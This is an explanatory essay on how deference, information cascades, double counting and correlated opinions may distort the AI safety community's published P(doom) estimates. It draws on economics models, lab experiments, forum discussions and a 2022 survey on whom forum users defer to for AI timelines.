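# Herding and deference in the AI safety community's estimates of catastrophe

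## What is being estimated and what it means to defer

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In probability notation, P(X) means the probability of X. The number is subjective and expresses how strongly that person expects the event, whatever their grounds. People who work on severe risks from advanced AI give such numbers in interviews, surveys and conversation, and the published ones range from well under 1% to above 99%. Anyone who wants to learn from these estimates needs to know how many were reached independently, because ten people who each worked out an estimate provide better evidence than one person who did so and nine who adopted the result.

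### The term and its several meanings

The term p(doom) started as an inside joke. *Not Even Wrong*, from the Cosmos Institute, traces it to the late 2000s and the rationalists, the online community around the forum LessWrong. The earliest known use is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). A year later Tyler advised readers not to take their p(DOOM) from organisations that raise money to prevent doom, so concern about adopting other people's estimates is nearly as old as the term. Newspapers picked up the term only in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of catastrophe.

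Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist about AI, did not coin the term p(doom) and dislikes it. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, and that they now traded p(doom) instead. One of his objections is that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen.

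They may not have the same event in mind. *Disambiguating Doom* lists several meanings "doom" could have: the death of billions, the death of everyone, or an "existential disaster", the loss of a large part of the future's potential value, which need not kill anyone. A commenter under *Taboo p(doom)* imagines two people with identical figures, one expecting machines to take humans apart for their atoms and the other expecting humans to lose power slowly while living rather well. The researcher Paul Christiano has avoided the problem by publishing separate figures, including 20% for the death of most humans and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, both within ten years of building powerful AI. Someone who puts extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50% may tell people "45%", as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint has seen happen, and a listener will take that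 to be the chance of extinction.

Deadlines and conditions also vary. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) distinguishes the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so over 80 to 200 years, and the chance of death given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human-level ability in every area). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post noted that someone who thinks current language models are a dead end, but that real AGI would be hard to control, can consistently hold a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

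A little arithmetic shows how much a single number can hide. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then

$$P(\text{doom by } T) = P(\text{AGI by } T) \times P(\text{doom by } T \mid \text{AGI by } T).$$

Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it does, arrives at a P(doom) of 15%. Someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely by then and gives catastrophe about a 17% chance if it arrives will report about the same number, despite disagreeing widely on both factors. The first factor depends on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so a person who adopts someone else's timeline is partly deferring to them in any P(doom) with a deadline. Evidence that people defer on timelines is still not evidence that they defer on P(doom) as a whole, since they may estimate the second factor themselves.

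People can also seem to disagree when they expect the same thing. In the discussion under King's post, a commenter imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think humanity will very likely lose control to AI but doubt that AI will kill everyone. Alice puts the chance of doom at 90% because she counts loss of control, while Bob says 5% because he counts only deaths, so Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humans will stay in charge.

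No outcome has yet tested anyone's estimate of P(doom). The Cosmos Institute contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo the calculation. P(doom) has no such records behind it, because the event would happen at most once, and in the case of extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. If one forecaster says 10% by 2100, another says 50%, and the century ends without catastrophe, the evidence favours the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1, because the first forecaster gave that result a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.5. In weather forecasting, track records eventually distinguish well-reasoned numbers from copied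 ones, but with P(doom) the two can remain indistinguishable for decades.

### Who exchanges the numbers

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forecasters and writers who work on severe risks from advanced AI. It has no clear boundary. Many members have ties to the online forum LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A good number live in or visit the San Francisco Bay Area.

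People in the AI safety community constantly see each other's estimates in forum posts and comments. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, has made "What's your P(doom)?" a recurring segment. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a list of statements by prominent scientists, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, many of which include numbers. A footnote to that list describes people at Silicon Valley parties trading the numbers "a bit like baseball cards". The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a retreat for leaders in the field, polled the attendees and posted the distribution of their answers. Anyone active in the community has probably heard a few dozen figures before settling on their own.

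King calls the term a shibboleth and thinks many people state a high number to show which group they belong to. If someone does this, the number may be a poor guide even to what they believe.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

Nadia, an invented researcher, has read the main arguments for and against expecting an AI catastrophe, and her own reasoning leads her to estimate a 5% chance of one. She then learns that her colleagues, whom she considers careful and well informed, estimate around 25%, but they have no time to explain why. She thinks they have probably noticed things she has missed, so she gives their view and her own equal weight and raises her estimate to 15%.

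Her independent impression is 5%. *Independent impressions* (Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA, 2021) defines this as roughly what one would believe without updating on what other people believe and how trustworthy their judgment seems. Her all-things-considered view, which includes that update, is 15%. Both are honest answers to "What is your P(doom)?", so her listeners cannot tell which one she is giving unless she specifies.

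An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. If a colleague had shown Nadia a flaw in her reasoning, and she had seen the flaw for herself, the 5% would have changed.

The EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry traces the idea to the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where a commenter, Rolf Nelson, regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's. Hal Finney then wrote a post about it. According to the entry, Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered" (a credence is a degree of belief). Philosophers have a similar concept. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who accepts that the experts are probably right but remains "inclined" towards her old view, which still seems true to her because she cannot yet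 find the mistake in her original reasoning.

The distinction matters in this field. Hinton has given both kinds of estimate. His own is more than 50%, and it falls to 10 to 20% when he allows for people he knows who think the risk is lower. The book lists only the higher number.

### What counts as deference

Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it, rather than from assessing the reasons for it. People also use the word more loosely. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) urged forum users to name the people they had deferred to in their forecasts. A reader who knew the term from formal epistemology replied that it was being used for at least three different processes.

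Different ways of deferring can move Nadia's 5% estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a colleague tells her 25%. She might adopt that figure outright, or move part of the way, to 15%. She might also treat the colleague's opinion as evidence for or against the claim. The reader who commented on Clarke's post cited a rule for people who have no other evidence on a question, which is to multiply their own starting odds by the other person's odds. If Nadia's 5% were only a hunch, her odds would be 1 to 19. Her colleague's 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the product is 1 to 57, or a little under 2%. Her estimate would fall even though her colleague is more worried than she is, because this rule treats any figure below 50% as evidence against the claim.

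That looks perverse, but whether it is depends on where the colleague started. Suppose he started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then learned something that raised his estimate to 25%, multiplying his odds by 33. If Nadia knows this, and his evidence doesn't overlap with hers, she should multiply her own odds by 33 too, which takes her to about 63%. The same "25%" can therefore justify an answer of 2% or 63%, and people exchanging estimates rarely mention their starting points.

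Listeners can also deliberately move their estimates away from a speaker's. Another commenter under Clarke's post called this anti-deference and gave the example of the AI critic Gary Marcus. If Marcus argues that current systems cannot lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, hearing him may make people expect AGI sooner. The example is about timelines, but a sceptic's P(doom) could plausibly provoke the same reaction.

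Clarke was explicit that taking up an argument one finds convincing does not count as deference. A short note titled *Epistemic deference* says that deference ends when someone knows the "full story", meaning both the reasons for a position and the reasons of those who reject it. Such a person has become an expert of sorts and has nothing left to defer about. The note also separates deference from epistemic modesty, the view that one's belief should follow the balance of opinion among equally or better placed judges. Deference doesn't require weighing many opinions in this way, since a person can defer to a single guru and ignore everybody else.

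In conversation, persuasion and deference are hard to tell apart. One of Clarke's commenters warned that a listener who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may feel convinced by the reasons while really using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. This seems right, so people's reports of having "looked at the arguments" deserve some caution.

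### Deferring on facts and deferring to authority

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes epistemic deferring from deferring to authority. In epistemic deferring, people give someone else's view more weight because that person is better placed to know, as when they ask someone who knows the town where to get coffee. In deferring to authority, they go along with a view because a formal or social arrangement calls for it. An employee who puts up a fire alarm because the boss wants one there is deferring in this second sense, and needs no belief about fire alarms to do so. Large projects depend on deferring to authority because a big team will never agree on every design choice.

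Problems arise when people confuse deferring about what to do with deferring about what to believe. A research group may reasonably coordinate by planning on the assumption that catastrophe is likely, and a new employee may go from working under that assumption to believing it. Cotton-Barratt thinks this happens easily because a boss often does know more. Status adds to the confusion. Prominent people enjoy finding that others have independently reached their conclusions, since it suggests good judgment, and this gives junior people a reason to present a borrowed view as their own. Cotton-Barratt also argues that effective altruists are too reluctant to ask for plain obedience on matters of coordination, so groups rely on social pressure to believe the same things, which coordinates people less well and damages their thinking more.

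In a group, deferral forms chains. Nadia relies on a colleague, who relies on a well-known writer, who formed a view some years ago. Cotton-Barratt notes that people at the far end of such a chain have almost no contact with whoever did the original thinking. If the writer changes her mind, they take time to find out. And an observer who finds the view in twenty places cannot tell how many people reached it independently.

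### Four ways to end up with similar numbers

Suppose Nadia's whole department now reports figures between 12% and 18%. This could be herding, which means that people have adjusted their stated estimates to one another's, so the estimates lie closer together than their own information warrants. The term applies whatever the motive, whether respect for colleagues or a wish not to look strange.

An information cascade is a more specific process, and it requires no conformism. Suppose the researchers announce one after another whether they put the risk above or below 10%. The first two say "above". The third has evidence pointing mildly the other way, but reasons that two people's evidence probably outweighs her own, and says "above" too. The fourth hears all three and does the same. Everyone has acted sensibly, but from the third speaker onwards the announcements carry no new information.

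Anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate, can happen even when the person estimating has no respect for the source. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of his personal estimates for various existential risks and warned that they showed only the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the worry that people could still anchor on them too strongly. A reader of the table may start from Ord's figure and adjust too little, while sincerely believing the estimate is her own.

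The agreement may also be honest, since researchers who study the same experiments and reason competently about them should reach similar estimates without copying one another. An outsider can still double count by treating several opinions that rest on one source as separate evidence. Clarke suspected something like this of timelines, where everybody seemed to be updating on everybody else while the knowledge came from perhaps ten people, and thought discussion of P(doom) might suffer from the same lack of clarity.

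Asking people for their independent impressions would help distinguish these cases. If Nadia's colleagues give widely different estimates once they set each other's opinions aside, deference was keeping their estimates similar. If their estimates stay close, shared evidence becomes the more likely explanation, but anchoring remains possible because people can't set aside an influence they don't know about.

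## How copied estimates can mislead a group

A group can reach a badly wrong conclusion even when each member reasons sensibly about what the others say. Two economics papers, written independently and published in 1992, explained how this can happen when people choose one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew. A newcomer to AI safety is in much the same position if she can see that her colleagues are worried but hasn't heard why.

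### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who must each adopt or reject something. To apply the model to AI, suppose the people are researchers who each announce either "worried" or "not worried". One answer is right, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each researcher has one private piece of evidence, which economists call a signal, and it points to the right answer 60% of the time. The signals are independent. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but sees only her own signal, and anyone whose evidence balances exactly flips a coin.

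The first researcher has only her own signal, so she announces the answer it favours. The second can infer her signal from her announcement. If his own signal agrees with hers, he announces the same answer. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin.

Suppose the first two researchers both say "worried", but the third researcher's signal points the other way. The first must have had a signal for "worried", which cancels out the third's. The second may have flipped a coin, but that announcement is still slight evidence for "worried". The third is therefore 53% confident that "worried" is right, and says "worried". She would have said it with either signal, so an information cascade has begun, and everyone after her will say "worried" too. If the first two had disagreed, their announcements would have cancelled out, and the third researcher would have been in the same position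 as the first.

Now let "worried" be the right answer. The chances for the first two announcements are

$$P(\text{both right}) = 0.6 \times (0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4) = 0.48$$

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.4 \times (0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6) = 0.28$$

which leaves 0.24 for a split. After a split the next two researchers face the same chances again, so sooner or later a cascade starts. The share of groups that end in the wrong one is 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%. It rarely takes long: the chance that ten researchers get through without a cascade is 0.24 to the fifth power, which is less than 0.1%.

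A researcher who ignored everybody else would be wrong 40% of the time, so listening to the others barely helps. If 100 researchers instead wrote down what their own signals favoured, without hearing one another, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers have the same evidence in both cases, but in a cascade they share almost none of it. Stronger evidence only partly solves the problem, since 19% of groups still end up in the wrong cascade when signals are right 75% of the time.

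*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. They all know beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private signal about which is better, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers her signal from her choice. His own signal cancels it, so he relies on the 51% and also goes to A. He would have chosen A whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. The same is true of everyone after them, and all hundred people eat at A.

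The second person chose reasonably. But if he had followed his own signal, the third would have known that the evidence so far was evenly split and followed her own signal to B, and the rest would have followed her. Banerjee calls the harm that his choice does to everyone later in the queue the herd externality. Because of it, people who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else chose. Those few would choose less well, but everyone after them would have much more evidence.

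### Strong leaders and weak consensus

Small differences in skill can have large effects on a cascade. Suppose the first researcher's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time. The second researcher knows her signal is slightly better than his, so he always follows her, and so does everyone after him. The group is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when the first researcher is no better than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third researcher onwards would be better off if the first were slightly less reliable than the others, because the second would then use his own signal.

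They also point out that a better-informed person who speaks late can break a cascade, since she has more reason to trust her own evidence than earlier speakers had to trust theirs. It might be best, then, for the least expert to speak first and the most expert last. They find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself, because the best-informed usually lose the least by deciding early, and others wait to see what they do. In AI safety, many people encounter the views of a few well-known writers before forming their own, which is close to the worst order in the model.

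Cascades of this kind are fragile, however. The thousandth researcher has heard 999 announcements, but if she understands how they came about, she knows that only two carried information and that together they give "worried" about a 63% chance of being right. Public evidence slightly weaker than one person's signal would be enough to make people use their own signals again, even if millions had already followed the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a group of 1,000 would end up in the right cascade if each person's signal were right 75% of the time. The result was 81% without public evidence, 86% with one public release on average, and 98% with ten.

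In one real example, growers in a New Mexico village took up a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% within two years because the villagers decided it tasted worse. They could find this out by eating it. People who estimate P(doom) also get public evidence as researchers study new AI systems, but none of it bears on the outcome so directly. A mistaken consensus about P(doom) could therefore last longer than the one about maize.

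### Cascades in the laboratory

People behave roughly this way when the conditions match the model. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid subjects for correctly guessing which of two urns they were drawing from. Each subject saw a draw privately, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed publicly. Once the first guesses agreed, a rational subject would follow them whatever she had drawn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses gave people good reason to follow.

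Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, as when someone has an incentive to write a report that agrees with everyone else's. They saw substantial cascades in that version too. Concern for reputation could have a similar effect outside the laboratory.

These experiments show that people will set aside their own evidence in favour of what others have said, even when nobody pays them to conform. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens on a subject like AI. The subjects in Anderson and Holt's experiment knew that everybody had the same kind of evidence and could work out, at least roughly, how much weight a prediction deserved, which nobody can do for a colleague's opinion about catastrophe.

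### Why a number reveals more than a choice

A cascade can form only if people's public choices are too coarse to show how confident they are. In the model, a researcher says "worried" whether she is 53% or 90% confident, so others can't see her doubts, as they could if she stated a probability.

Suppose the same researchers announce how likely they think it is that "worried" is the right answer. The first has a signal favoring "worried" and says 60%. The second says 69% if his signal agrees and 50% if it doesn't. Either way, the third can tell which signal the second had. Because every announcement reveals a signal in this way, a long enough queue of people who reason correctly will find the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, citing In Ho Lee, who showed that groups generally converge on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range.

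The cascade model fits P(doom) imperfectly because P(doom) is a number, not a yes-or-no choice. It may better fit yes-or-no choices that others in the AI safety community can see, such as whether to sign an open letter, take a job at a safety organisation, or call oneself worried at all. A cascade could therefore affect who joins the community, even if its members' estimates stay informative. People also tend to give round figures. Someone who hears "10%" all around her, and whose own evidence would justify 12%, will probably say "10%" as well, so her evidence is lost to the group as it would be in a cascade.

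Rational cascades also cannot explain a group that is often both certain and wrong. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, give a simple limit. If two answers start out equally likely, the chance that a person who reasons correctly will reach confidence *q* or more in the wrong one is at most

$$\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

At 99% confidence this comes to 1 in 99, whatever the person has seen and whoever she has listened to. People who reason correctly in a cascade will often be wrong, but they will know that they might be. If many people in a community were 99% sure of something false, a cascade of correct reasoning would not explain it.

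### Counting the same evidence again and again

When people state numbers, the more likely failure is double counting, which Eyster and Rabin modeled. In their model, each speaker receives a private signal and hears the exact probability that every earlier speaker gave. Speakers combine this information correctly, except that they treat each earlier probability as if it were based only on the private signal of the person who stated it.

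The second speaker makes no error, because the first had nobody to listen to. The third hears both and adds up their evidence without noticing that the second speaker's number already includes the first speaker's signal, so she counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it once from the first speaker, once from the second and twice from the third, for a total of four. The count doubles with each speaker, and the tenth counts the first signal 256 times.

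A small example shows how quickly copied estimates can inflate a group's confidence. Suppose a claim starts at 50%. The first speaker has weak evidence for it and says 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The others have no evidence of their own. The second speaker repeats 60%. The third treats the two estimates as independent, multiplies the odds and says 69%. Each later speaker does the same with all the estimates so far, so the fourth says 84%, the fifth 96% and the sixth 99.8%, even though the group has no more evidence than the first speaker had.

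In a full version of the model, the later speakers do have evidence, and occasionally it is very strong. Even so, about 11% of groups in Eyster and Rabin's simulations ended up fully confident of the wrong answer. By the tenth speaker, naive speakers gave the truth a chance of 5% or less in 11% of runs, compared with 0.2% of runs for speakers who allowed for the repetition. In a variant where three people take turns forever, each would eventually learn the truth from her own evidence if she ignored the other two, but all three can become certain of something false because they listen to each other.

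The model is deliberately extreme, and Eyster and Rabin say they did not design it to fit real behaviour closely. It implies that everyone's estimate ends up close to 0%, or everyone's ends up close to 100%. Published P(doom) figures are spread far too widely for that, so people in the AI safety community evidently don't give every figure they hear full weight as fresh evidence. Some of them may still do so in part, which would give the early figures too much influence without making everyone nearly certain.

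The error is hard to avoid completely. Suppose Ben and Carla have both heard Ann's estimate and added their own evidence to it. To count all the evidence once, a listener should add up the evidence behind Ben's and Carla's estimates and then subtract Ann's once, because both include it. If Ben's and Carla's estimates are held fixed, the listener should therefore be less confident the more confident Ann was. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that in almost all settings rational people would imitate others only to a limited extent, and would often do the opposite of what some of them did, because earlier imitation has made the group's behaviour so repetitive. They think it unrealistic to expect people to discount the repetition fully. To do so in a conversation about P(doom), a listener would first have to know who had heard whose estimates.

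### Who gets heard

Repetition also gives some people more influence than their evidence justifies. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, they show that when people have this bias, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is.

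In their model, people talk repeatedly, and in each round everyone replaces her estimate with the average of her own and those of the people she listens to. This works well in the first round, when all the estimates are new. In later rounds she hears the same information again, mixed in different proportions, but keeps averaging as if it were new.

In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) calculated each person's influence in a network of four people. Person 1 listens only to person 4, person 2 listens to 1 and 3, person 3 listens to all the others, and person 4 listens to 1 and 3. If they keep averaging their own estimates with those they hear, they eventually agree on a figure that gives 38% of the weight to person 1's starting estimate, 7% to person 2's, 19% to person 3's and 36% to person 4's. If their information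 is equally good, each should have 25%. Person 1 is influential because everyone else listens to her. Persons 3 and 4 each have two listeners, but person 4 has almost twice as much influence because person 1 is one of his.

Suppose the four start with P(doom) estimates of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Person 3 hears everyone, so she reaches the plain average of 20% after the first round and would do best to stop there. In the second round she hears 30%, 23% and 23%, and moves up to 24%. The group settles at about 25%. If person 2 had held the 50% estimate instead, the group would have settled at about 13%, even though the evidence was the same.

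Brandts and colleagues then tested the model on groups of four people. Each person received a private signal that was close to a hidden number on average, and the group exchanged estimates of that number for sixteen rounds. They did this four times, with a new number each time, and earned more the closer their estimates were. Everyone could see a diagram of the network throughout. In a balanced network, where the four sat in a circle and listened to their neighbours, the estimates moved towards equal weights, as the model predicts. In the unbalanced network, they moved towards unequal weights, which came close to the predicted weights with practice.

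An earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues found instead that people who listened to many others had the most influence. When Brandts and colleagues repeated the test on the same network, their results again agreed with persuasion bias. The evidence for the exact model is therefore somewhat contested, but in both experiments the shape of the network affected who had influence. A few people in AI safety write for large audiences, so someone they read closely could have a lot of influence without being well known.

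### How long the first number lasts

Splitting the difference with colleagues, as the invented researcher Nadia did, is a reasonable compromise for one person, but it has stranger effects when everyone does it.

Suppose people give their P(doom) one after another. Each has a private reading of the evidence, *x*, and all the readings are equally reliable and independent. The first speaker states her reading. Every later speaker states *D* times the running average of the guesses so far, plus (1 − *D*) times his own reading. *D* measures deference: at 0 people ignore each other, and at 1 they only repeat the average. Nadia's compromise is *D* = 0.5. If *A* with a subscript stands for the average after that many speakers, the guess of speaker *k* is

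$$g_k = D\,A_{k-1} + (1-D)\,x_k.$$

The new average combines the *k* − 1 earlier guesses with this one, which gives

$$A_k = \frac{k-1+D}{k}\,A_{k-1} + \frac{1-D}{k}\,x_k.$$

Each new speaker therefore multiplies the weight on everything already in the average by (*k* − 1 + *D*)/*k*. The first speaker's reading starts with a weight of 1. At *D* = 0.5 the second speaker cuts it to 1.5/2, or 75%, and the third multiplies that by 2.5/3, which leaves 62.5%. After *n* speakers the weight is

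$$w_n = \prod_{k=2}^{n} \frac{k-1+D}{k} \approx \frac{n^{D-1}}{\Gamma(1+D)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Here it is only a correction factor of about 0.9. The table gives the results after 100 speakers. Its third column shows how many independent readings would produce an equally accurate average. The last shows the average to expect if the first speaker's reading is 50% and everybody else's readings scatter around 10%.

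| Deference *D* | Weight on the first reading | Equivalent independent readings | Average if the first reading is 50% and the rest are near 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 42 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 8 | 24% |

At *D* = 0.75, one unusual opening figure more than doubles the group's estimate, even after 99 more people have added their own readings. The effect eventually wears off because, unlike a cascade, this process never stops taking in new evidence, but it wears off slowly. The first reading's weight would fall to 1% only after about 13,000 speakers at *D* = 0.5, and about 140 million at *D* = 0.75.

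In this example, someone who knew the value of *D* and the order of the speakers could recover each private reading. If Nadia says 15% after hearing an average of 25%, and she always splits the difference between that average and her own reading, her reading must have been 5%. But in practice people don't announce how much they deferred or whom they had already heard.

An outsider who sees only the final guesses will also trust them too much. Deference pulls the guesses together, and at *D* = 0.75 their spread is only about a quarter of the spread of the private readings. The usual margin of error for an average is the spread of the guesses divided by the square root of the number of people. At *D* = 0.75 this margin is more than ten times too small, because deference narrows the spread while making the average less accurate.

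The rule is a simplification. Real people defer by different amounts, talk to each other more than once and hear some colleagues but not others. Someone who joins late has usually read arguments as well as numbers, and those arguments may justify moving toward the others' estimates. But even when each person gives her own reading as much weight as everyone else's guesses combined (*D* = 0.5), the first speaker ends up with eleven times her fair share of influence.

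### How many estimates a list is worth

People's errors can also be correlated without copying, for example if they read the same book or relied on the same forecast. Whatever the cause, the correlation makes an average of their estimates less accurate in the same way. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

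The simplest case assumes that all *n* estimates are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have the same correlation, written ρ. If ρ is 0, learning that one person's estimate is too high says nothing about anyone else's. If ρ is 1, everybody makes the same mistake. When each estimate's error has variance σ², the variance of the average's error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

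An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If a list has 59 people's P(doom) figures and the correlation ρ is assumed to be 0.3, the effective number of independent estimates is 59/18.4, or about 3. The next table shows how this number changes with the length of the list and the correlation.

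| Estimates on the list | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 59 | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding people soon helps very little, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between estimates. At a correlation of 0.3, increasing the group from 59 people to 1,000 adds only about a tenth of one independent opinion. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of a further source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on each other. Adding one person who reasons from different evidence would improve the estimate more than adding hundreds who share the existing view.

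The value of 0.3 is an assumption. Measuring ρ requires comparing people's errors, and nobody knows the errors in estimates of P(doom). The spread of the estimates isn't enough to infer ρ either. If everybody has overlooked the same consideration, their numbers can still differ widely for other reasons. Close agreement doesn't prove that ρ is high, since very good forecasters would also agree. The formula is most useful for trying several values of ρ to see how much a conclusion depends on them.

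Correlation between estimates makes their average less reliable, but does not make it too high or too low. If the 59 estimates average 15%, 15% may still be the best single figure to take from them. Suppose one person's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. The average of 59 independent estimates would typically be off by less than 3 points, but with an effective number of 3.2 it would be off by about 11. Someone with a well-reasoned view of her own should therefore move much less towards the average in the second case than in the first.

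Copied estimates mislead a group more when the pooling method builds confidence by combining evidence. Suppose three colleagues have each raised their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 25%, which multiplies their odds by 33, and a fourth person, also starting at 1%, wants to combine what they know. If each found separate evidence, she should multiply her odds by 33 three times, which takes her to 99.7%. If all three read the same essay, she should multiply only once and stop at 25%, even though they would tell her the same thing in both cases.

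Statisticians have methods that account for such overlap. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* describes one for experts whose errors are correlated, and *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. All such methods need an estimate of the dependence, which for P(doom) would largely be guesswork.

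Assuming that estimates are independent can make the danger look smaller as well as larger. Some forecasters push a group's average probability further from 50%, reasoning that each member holds only part of the evidence and would be more confident with all of it. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average P(doom) of 15% into about 3%. But if the members mostly drew on the same few arguments, there was little separate evidence to combine, and the figure should have stayed near 15%.

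## Whom people in AI safety say they rely on

Correcting for copied estimates requires some idea of who copied whom. The best direct evidence is a small 2022 survey, which covers timelines rather than P(doom). For P(doom), there is little evidence beyond a few people's written accounts of how they reached their own numbers.

### The same ten people

By 2022 it had become fashionable in effective altruism to ask people for their AI timelines. Sam Clarke pointed out in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that many people had an answer, but probably only a small fraction had worked one out themselves, and hardly anyone mentioned where theirs came from. This led to the suspicion that everything the community knew about timelines came from about ten people, though that number was a guess and Clarke gave no count.

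Clarke expected several kinds of harm. People who double counted would become overconfident, meaning their views would be too hard to shift. The community might come to believe it had more or less settled the question simply because its members kept hearing the same views. Small groups whose members mostly talk to each other might converge on a date without good reason. And people might defer badly without finding out, because nobody describes how they defer and so nobody checks it.

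Clarke conceded in a footnote that convergence within a group can be useful, because some teams should be doing serious work on the assumption that AGI is close and others on the assumption that it is far off.

A commenter under the post had tried to trace one of these chains. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would very soon pass a certain threshold. Asked why they thought so, they said they knew a lot of smart people who believed it. The commenter then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The forecasts therefore amounted to something close to one independent forecast. The commenter has forgotten what the threshold was but remembers AI passing it about a year later. Hassabis ran one of the leading laboratories and was well placed to know. The people who relied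 on him ended up with a true belief, but almost none of them could or would explain it, so a listener couldn't judge how much to trust it.

Clarke asked people to name whoever they deferred to, advised them to ask others how they had arrived at their views, and offered some example answers. One speaker has thought for half an hour and put their own numbers into a framework built by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but doesn't know whether they accept its assumptions. Another uses Cotra's timelines because she seems to have thought about the subject most. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. Clarke thought the same habit might help with P(doom), where Nadia could say "5% on my own reading, and 15% after allowing for colleagues who haven't told me their reasons".

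Naming the source also makes a view easier to criticise. A researcher who was working on decision theory in 2016 used to give a long technical justification when asked why, and later regretted not saying that the main reason was that Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on it. The justification was true, but it hid the deference. A critic who hears "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does" can check whether Yudkowsky really thinks it and then argue with his reasons, while a critic who hears only the view faces what looks like a consensus. One reader worried that people would stop defending their positions, and thought it healthy to put forward the best arguments for a view one acts on. The researcher and the reader agreed that a speaker can do both, giving first the cause of the belief and then the best case for it.

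### The 2022 survey

Clarke's post ended with a link to a survey that anyone could take. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AGI soon, had suggested it. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could also name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that respondents most often named "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any answer besides these two. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the large funder Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four about twice as often as anyone lower on the list, or more, so Cotra received roughly four or more times as many mentions as anyone outside these six answers.

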